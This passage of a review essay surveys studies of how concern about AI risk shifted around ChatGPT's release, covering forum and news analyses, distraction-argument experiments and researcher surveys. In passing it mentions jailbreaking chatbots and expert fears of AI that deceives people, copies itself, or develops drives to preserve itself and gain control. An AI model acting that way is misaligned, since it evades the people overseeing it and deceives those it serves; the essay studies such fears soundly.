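The share of posts labelled tangible rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. The researchers preferred a second estimate, which used the lean scores and left out the 45% of posts that least resembled any of the model sentences. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the average post moved 0.044 towards tangible risk, and the effect size was 0.41. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average post after the release would lean further towards tangible risk than about 66% of the earlier posts. The researchers call this effect medium to large, but by the usual benchmarks it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

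They ran the same test for GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and found an effect of 0.29. This result was less robust, because it stopped being statistically significant when they kept only the posts closest to the model sentences. It also isn't independent evidence, since every post written after GPT-4's release was also written after ChatGPT's.

These figures are shares or averages, but the published percentages and test statistic together imply about 281 posts in the year before ChatGPT and 603 in the year after. Tangible posts roughly tripled, from about 80 to 238, and abstract posts rose from about 201 to 365. Abstract risk's share of posts therefore fell by 11 percentage points even though the number of posts about it grew by about 80%. Practical concerns had been added to speculative ones, and most posts after the release were still about abstract risk.

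### How much of the shift came from the word "ChatGPT"?

One of the model sentences for tangible risk is a warning that people can "jailbreak" ChatGPT, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules. ChatGPT did not exist in the first year, so only later posts could mention it, which gave them an additional way to score as tangible.

Any one of the 32 tangible sentences has almost no effect on the average match, but it can have a large effect on the best match, which makes up 70% of the score. Suppose a 2023 post about jailbreaking ChatGPT matches the ChatGPT sentence at 0.60 and its next-best tangible sentence at 0.50. The ChatGPT sentence then adds 0.07 to the post's tangible score, more than the average shift of 0.044.

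Most posts would have gained less than this. The program compares meanings as well as words, so a 2022 post about misusing GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would also have somewhat resembled the sentence. In a long post that mentioned ChatGPT only once, averaging the chunks would have weakened the match.

If the tangible share had stayed at 28.5%, about 172 of the later posts would have been labeled tangible instead of 238. The shift would therefore disappear if about 66 of those 238 posts, or 28%, were labeled tangible only because of the ChatGPT sentence or others like it. That seems like a lot for one sentence to account for, but not for a whole list that the researchers wrote after the release with the later posts in front of them.

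They repeated the analysis in four ways and found a shift in the same direction each time. But all four used the same 64 sentences, so all four would share this bias. Leaving out low-scoring posts might make the bias worse, because it keeps the posts that most resemble the model sentences. A better check would be to remove every sentence that names a product released after November 2022 and score the posts again.

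The choice of topics is a bigger problem. The researchers picked the two topics partly because activity in them seemed to change around the two releases. The main words in the "tangible" topic included "language", "llm" (large language model) and "actor", so "tangible risk" mostly meant the misuse of language models, which people were bound to discuss more once millions were using one. A category that covered every present harm, including biased software and surveillance, might have grown less.

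The tangible share probably rose, since members had a new system to experiment on and worry about, but 11 points may be too high. Some of the rise may also be conversion. For example, a post that tests whether a current model deceives people has an abstract theme but a tangible style, so the program may have labelled it tangible.

### Did the same people write both kinds of post?

The researchers concluded that LessWrong had not split into two camps. With nearly all the posts included, 94% of authors had written about both kinds of risk, but the figure fell to 2.3% when the researchers kept only the posts that most resembled the model sentences.

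The 94% cannot refer to all 454 authors in the full collection, because only about 318 posts were tangible. Unless many posts had several authors, no more than about 70% of the authors could have written a tangible post. The researchers may have counted only people who wrote several posts, or used some other method. The 2.3% is also hard to interpret, because few authors would have had two posts left after so much filtering. People's difficulty in sorting the 40 posts is better evidence that forum members discussed both kinds of risk, often in the same post.

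Even if most authors did write about both kinds of risk, newcomers could have caused the shift. The number of posts more than doubled, and people who joined because of ChatGPT may have covered both but written more about tangible risks. The overlap figures combine the two years, so they cannot show whether individual members changed their interests.

### Six times as much news

News coverage of AI grew even faster than LessWrong. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers 5,846 articles published by 18 popular, free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Its abstract says that attention rose tenfold, but in its results the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

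The researchers used a program to label the situations described in sentences about AI. The word "warn", for example, indicates a warning. They selected the labels connected with danger, such as risk, crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else.

Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences that contained danger labels, half from each period. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the rest it was a remedy or its role was balanced or unclear. After ChatGPT, it was the source in about two thirds. Much of the increase came from practical concerns, such as fraudulent emails, cheating in exams and harm to the mental health of people who talk to chatbots. But sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also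 rose, from about 15% of the sample to about 29%. A warning about "the dangers of AI" that names no danger is neither clearly speculative nor clearly practical, so sorting every worry into one of those two groups would require guesswork.

The share of writing about speculative subjects stayed about the same. About 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI in each period, while the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. References to catastrophes rose from 65 to 442 but made up about the same proportion of the text. Neither count measures concern exactly, since an article can mention AGI with enthusiasm and a catastrophe may have nothing to do with AI. Still, if practical concerns had replaced speculative ones, we would expect at least one of these counts to have fallen.

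| Texts | Subject | Share before and after | Number before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts, one year each side | Abstract risk | 71.5%, 60.5% | About 201, 365 |
| LessWrong posts, one year each side | Tangible risk | 28.5%, 39.5% | About 80, 238 |
| News articles, six months each side | AGI | 1.9%, 1.9% | 15, 100 |
| News articles, six months each side | Danger of any kind | 37.7%, 44.8% | About 300, 2,260 |

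The share of AI articles that mentioned AGI stayed about the same, but AGI came up far more often in general news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* makes the same point about its own results.

The mix of publishers also changed. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample predate the release, and the five Indian sites published about ten times as much after it, while BuzzFeed's coverage tripled. If the sites that published mostly after the release had more alarming coverage than the others, the danger share could have risen even if no site changed its tone. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth in coverage. That would affect the counts more than the shares.

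### Who wrote about extinction in Sweden

A small study of Swedish newspapers shows how much a debate can depend on a few people. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and judged that 74 were really about it. Three academics divided up the articles and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete, current problems, and long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

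The three readers found 31 articles about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 without a central argument about risk. All three kinds became more frequent after ChatGPT, with articles about short-term risks increasing most and those about long-term risks increasing more modestly. Short-term concerns were again added to long-term ones without replacing them, although a few more or fewer articles would change this finding. The readers also mostly worked on separate articles, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

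The authors' backgrounds mattered a great deal:

| Main argument | Academics | Industry | Industry and academics together | Campaign groups and other organisations | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-term risk | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| No risk | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors, but none of them wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. Without those four, Sweden's long-term debate would have been more than a third smaller. The long-term share would probably also have fallen, without any change in views, if a few more computer scientists had written for newspapers.

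The label "long-term" is also misleading for some of these articles. In one from February 2023, the writer accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI, so the danger was close. Bruinsma and colleagues classified the article as long-term because it was about a threat to humanity's existence. Like the researchers behind the Moral Machine, the writer took up a speculative concern because the technology seemed near.

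### How small was the fear of extinction?

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could appear in more than one category.

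| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential risks, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
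| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

About one article in 14 in this coverage discussed existential risk. That was around 1,180 articles, nearly four times as many as discussed environmental risks. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. The figures combine almost three years, including 11 months before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether the share was rising or falling.

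They are also less exact than they look. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 effects with their own, they found that the model had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Such errors matter most for small categories. If the model had wrongly placed even 2% of the articles under existential risk, those articles would make up more than a quarter of that category.

A study's choice of categories can affect its results more than errors in sorting articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos also wrote *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covered the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa but used a different list of risks. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20% of the American articles that reported negative effects, nearly three times the existential share in the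 27-country study. It was larger partly because it combined extinction and dangerous abilities with ordinary faults, such as safety rules that users can easily get around.

In their coverage of "AI safety", right-leaning American news sites concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control, while left-leaning sites wrote about systems that were unreliable or not capable enough. The same amount of "AI safety" coverage could therefore be mostly speculative on one site and mostly practical on another.

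## Whether fear of extinction draws concern away from present harms, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within weeks, critics argued that such warnings took attention away from harm AI was already causing.

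These critics feared that speculative worry about extinction would displace practical concerns, the reverse of the usual claim that practical concerns displace speculative ones as a technology gets nearer. Both views assume that the two kinds of concern compete, and the dispute over extinction led researchers to test that assumption directly.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. That month *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay replying to them, notes that politicians had by then discussed extinction in the White House and 10 Downing Street. In October Joy Buolamwini, who had tested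 face-analysis programs with Timnit Gebru, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverted money and legislators' attention. Crawford had raised this worry in 2016, and some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said much the same before ChatGPT's release.

Most of these critics didn't explain how the diversion would happen. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers briefly did in the magazine *Noema*, writing that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so public discussion tends to settle on the same few subjects. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects lose attention. Talk of extinction might take attention from sport or tax policy rather than from biased software. It might also make people more suspicious of AI in general, so that worries about different dangers rise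 together. Zhu tested the idea of limited attention on American polls and found that only some public issues competed with each other.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the critics' remarks into a formal argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
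- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows, but only if both premises are true.

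Swoboda and colleagues found the premises poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and frightened people. Some of the extra money could also pay for work on existing problems. Executives signed the May 2023 statement alongside academics, politicians and campaigners who had no AI products to sell. Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the analysis, works for the Future of Life Institute, which itself warns about advanced AI, but readers can check the objections for themselves.

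Companies also have different interests in this debate. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument in November 2023, warning that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate challenges. A company can benefit from talk about distant dangers if that talk delays rules for current products, or from dismissing those dangers if concern about them might lead to limits on its next model.

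The argument that fear of extinction distracts politicians is harder to dismiss, because legislatures have limited time to debate and draft laws. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of the British House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, although it would not rule out a catastrophe.

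### What happened to attention in 2023

Google searches showed little sign by the end of 2023 that warnings about extinction had displaced concern about existing harms. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that coverage. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by the same amount.

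Searches on all AI topics were rising, so these increases don't rule out a small distraction effect. After adjustment for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction went with somewhat fewer about copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Most topics showed no clear relationship. The adjustment assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

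Funding for work on AI's existing harms also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect what they thought before the spring.

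Governments differed in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects connected with extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. A two-day summit has less room for additional subjects than an executive order does, and the organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle existing harms.

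Nearly all of this evidence measures the amount of attention existing harms received, not their share of all attention to AI. Searches and grants for these harms grew, but that share may still have fallen. Critics who wanted biased software to be the main subject of AI policy could have moved further from that goal even while their organisations had more money and better-known leaders.

### Headlines about extinction

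Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. They registered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

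Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short introductory texts, on a single topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or politics would not affect the results.

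Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

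The table shows the differences in ratings between the group that read about existential risks and the group that read nothing. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, some would probably have looked significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
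| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Existential risks: capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Immediate harms: capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Immediate harms: capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms: capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
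| Immediate harms: impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Immediate harms: impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Headlines about extinction made people rate existential risks somewhat higher. Six of the last seven differences, which cover immediate harms, are also positive, and the only clearly significant one is an increase. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, most of the seven should be negative.

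The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so this result alone would be a reason to take distraction seriously. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where the figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But the experiments differed in design, since each participant in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in the third rated them all.

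In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential risks for both capability and likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms, but the ratings show that people think those harms are more probable, which someone terrified of extinction could also believe. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is strange if they took the existential risks literally, since few things could have a greater impact than human extinction. Perhaps they did not, or the ten-point scale was too short to show the difference.

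### Beyond a single sitting

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Participants could give every risk a high rating, so the experiments cannot show what happens when someone has to choose, such as an editor with room for one AI story, a foundation with one grant left or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the earlier experiments, but their main results come from ratings.

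*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating AI systems as people, still describes the distraction argument as contested for this reason. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because a government can neglect a problem that most of its citizens still worry about.

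Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had once accepted the distraction argument. When the experiments appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument had held up for policy either, because campaigners on existing harms and those on catastrophic risks had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate.

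Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news. The Harvard book talk in March 2026 was longer, at about an hour. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard a little about the subject, but by only 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. If this pattern is general, repeated warnings should affect the same person less and less. But the audience had chosen to attend, the speaker co-wrote the study, and the survey did not ask about existing harms.

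The experiments also don't show whether practical concerns reduce speculative ones, as we would expect if the usual claim were true. Results from the group that read about immediate harms could help answer this, but the article gives effect sizes only for headlines about existential risks. The effect may not be the same in both directions. People can easily go on worrying about fraud after hearing about extinction, but hearing about fraud every day might lead them to think of AI as an ordinary nuisance.

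### Changing the date

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk people read about, but not when it would arrive. To find out whether nearness itself changes people's concerns, researchers need to describe the same development with different arrival dates.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) describe an experiment with 2,440 American adults, run in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated how worried they were about losing work and said which policies they supported.

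Menon and Zhang's experiment comes close to following a single worry as the technology approaches, although it varied only the stated date. Earlier dates, the earliest being 2026, generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining workers, limiting automation or providing a universal basic income. The three forecast groups combined were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

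*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account of the study by Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry on its own. It also says that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the study's abstract. The 2060 result doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because one group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly fails to, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

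The result fits poorly with construal level theory, which would lead us to expect people to become more concerned about concrete matters, such as their own jobs, as the date approached. It fits better with the research on climate change, in which making the danger seem closer did not by itself increase people's engagement.

But the dates may not have changed how near people thought the technology was, since participants who read a forecast expected automation only a little sooner, if at all. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have been more believable than 2026, which was less than two years away. Similarly, *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* suggests that people who have to imagine a robot looking after them today may find the idea too futuristic to take seriously. An implausibly early date can therefore make a danger seem less real. The experiment is good evidence that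 announcing a near date does little, but weaker evidence about what happens when people come to believe one.

Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs, not about extinction or loss of control. Their results are evidence against the idea that a near date alone increases practical concern, but they don't show whether it reduces speculative concern. A fuller experiment would measure both kinds of concern and check whether each participant accepted the date. Following people over several years as their own forecasts change would be better still, because they would be reacting to dates they believed.

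### Which warnings persuade people to act

Campaigners want to know which warnings about AI will make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

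Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second-lowest in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six themes. The theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

Trippenbach and colleagues were not neutral, since they wanted to mobilise the public to demand regulation and had already argued that warnings about extinction were unlikely to do this. But they take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. They offer three psychological explanations, which they did not check in the message test: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and pay less attention to dangers that have no connection with their own lives.

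Nuclear war is a difficult case for their view, since huge numbers of people marched against a danger that was deadly and unprecedented in scale. They reply that nuclear war was less abstract than an AI takeover. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and millions of people remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War.

The test ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how well any of them works. Each theme had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Nobody had to sign or send anything, so the results show which messages people found compelling but not what they did next.

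Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* similarly points out that people might reject the May 2023 statement because they don't think AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war, yet still consider AI a large danger in absolute terms. A small pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, also suggests that a warning can raise concern when it isn't presented alongside competing issues. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read a warning may say it affected them out of politeness.

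The ranking of messages may nonetheless change what the public hears. Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who fear extinction to campaign on jobs and children instead. Campaigners who follow this advice, or Baum's similar argument for emphasising near-term AI, will sound more practical without fearing extinction any less.

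## What AI researchers, companies and governments worried about, 2016 to 2026

Studies of newspapers and forums can show what people wrote about AI, but seldom when they expected it to match humans. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about both their forecasts and their fears. It defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimate when this will happen and how likely the long-run effects are to be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Since 2022, some have also answered a more direct question about the chance that AI causes extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

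| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median chance of extinction or severe loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | 10% |

Respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates for the first three surveys, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the same 5% median for 2016 and 2022. The 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article that gives a median only for the direct question. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, so even the newest figures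 are nearly two years old.

The dates come from an average of all the forecasts, not from a typical researcher's answers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

### Did worry move when the date moved?

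The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The expected date moved 13 years closer in about 14 months. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

Despite those falls, the average answer to the direct question about extinction went from 15.7% to 16.2%. The falls alone would support the usual claim that speculative fears shrink as a technology gets closer, but if that claim were right, the extinction average should have fallen too. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a larger sample could easily have given an average anywhere from about 12% to 19%.

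By the end of 2024 the date had moved another five years closer and the median chance of extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, but the average had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. When three versions of the extinction question were combined, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, so the combined median would have been below 10% if that share had been 49%.

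Over eight years, researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI almost two decades earlier but changed their estimates of the chance of catastrophe only slightly. One reason may be that the surveys measure how likely researchers think a disaster is, not how much they think about it. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe could come to expect the technology 20 years sooner and still answer 5%, even if they now think about the risk every day. Their estimate should rise only if they believe society needed those 20 years to prepare.

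Belief in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher thought there was about an even chance that it was broadly correct.

### Different samples and different questions

Each survey used a new sample, so differences in the results could reflect who answered rather than a change in opinion. The first two surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, and the third expanded this to six conferences and journals, although Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the answers. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. AI Impacts also suspects that the 2024 sample had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers see the newest systems first. Surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their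 field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

Comparisons with other surveys are riskier still. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; short version 2014) found that the median expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050, and gave about a one-in-three chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Charting that result with AI Impacts' 2016 figure would make it seem that experts suddenly expected human-level AI a decade or two later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median chance of the worst outcome was 2%. Placing that figure between those from AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys would make worry seem to have halved and then recovered.

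The wording of a question affects the answers even within one survey. When AI Impacts asked about machines doing every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date in the 2023 survey moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but nobody knows why the dates differ. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability also expected human-level AI in 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 34. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

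These effects make any single figure doubtful, but they have less effect on comparisons between the four surveys, because AI Impacts kept its main questions almost unchanged.

### Which dangers researchers put first

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern, with the 2024 figures from Portfolio.

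| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

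In 2024, 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Most of the scenarios that ranked above it involve people using AI against other people, and some were already happening. So practical concerns ranked higher, but they were not replacing speculative ones, because concern about the top two scenarios fell by two or three points between the surveys while the estimated chance of extinction rose.

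A researcher could call all 11 scenarios extremely concerning. In a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The results are compatible if many researchers take the danger seriously but few put it first. Researchers gave a similar impression in 2023, when 54% called aligning advanced AI a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

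### Too far away to worry about

Field compared experts with each other to look for a link between when they expected AGI and how much they worried about it. Of the 111 respondents, 42% agreed that AGI, defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. This belief was closely correlated with other beliefs, and the experts fell into two broad groups. One group saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved, and thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

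On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the statement that AGI was too far away to worry about, compared with 3.18 for academics. This is the opposite of what the usual claim predicts, since the safety researchers, who were less willing to accept distance as a reason not to worry, also had the most speculative concerns. The result fits Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars much better.

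Field's survey does not show, however, that expecting AGI sooner makes people worry. The statement that AGI is too distant mixes a forecast with a judgement, so someone who expects AGI in 2100 but wants to prepare now would disagree with it. People who already fear AI may also choose to work on safety, and Field recruited most of the ten or so safety researchers through a single fellowship. People in industry agreed slightly less than academics that AGI is too distant, with an average of 2.93, but slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated.

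Not everyone tied catastrophe to AGI. Some 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and more than three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so roughly a fifth or more must have held both views.

### The next five years

The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned in late 2025 considered a much shorter period, ending in 2030. When each chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). The experts didn't agree on which risks were most worrying. If they had chosen at random from the 24 risks on the list, each risk would have got 12.5%, and the most popular answer got only about twice that.

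The weapons and cyberattacks categories covered people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covered both misuse by people and AI that deceives people or copies itself. Experts gave misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions, and 9% if companies and governments took cost-effective ones. These are high figures for a danger that many people still considered science fiction, though the study's definition of catastrophe included events far short of extinction.

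A five-year limit also favours practical concerns, because someone whose greatest fear was losing control of AI in 2040 had to name something else.

### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge AI's nearness by what the best systems can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they considered "normal" technologies despite their importance. They treated inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption can take decades, because a company that buys a new tool has to reorganise its work before it gains much, and rules in areas such as medicine slow adoption further.

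On this view, a system could pass every test of human-level ability long before its effects appeared, so society would have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to want to keep people in charge, and thought supervising AI might become a large part of human work. They considered a catastrophic loss of control highly speculative and preferred policies that would help society recover from many kinds of shock.

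Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using a chatbot for small tasks, such as finding a recipe, is different from reorganizing a hospital around it. Both contributed to the report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as one of the writers.

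### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

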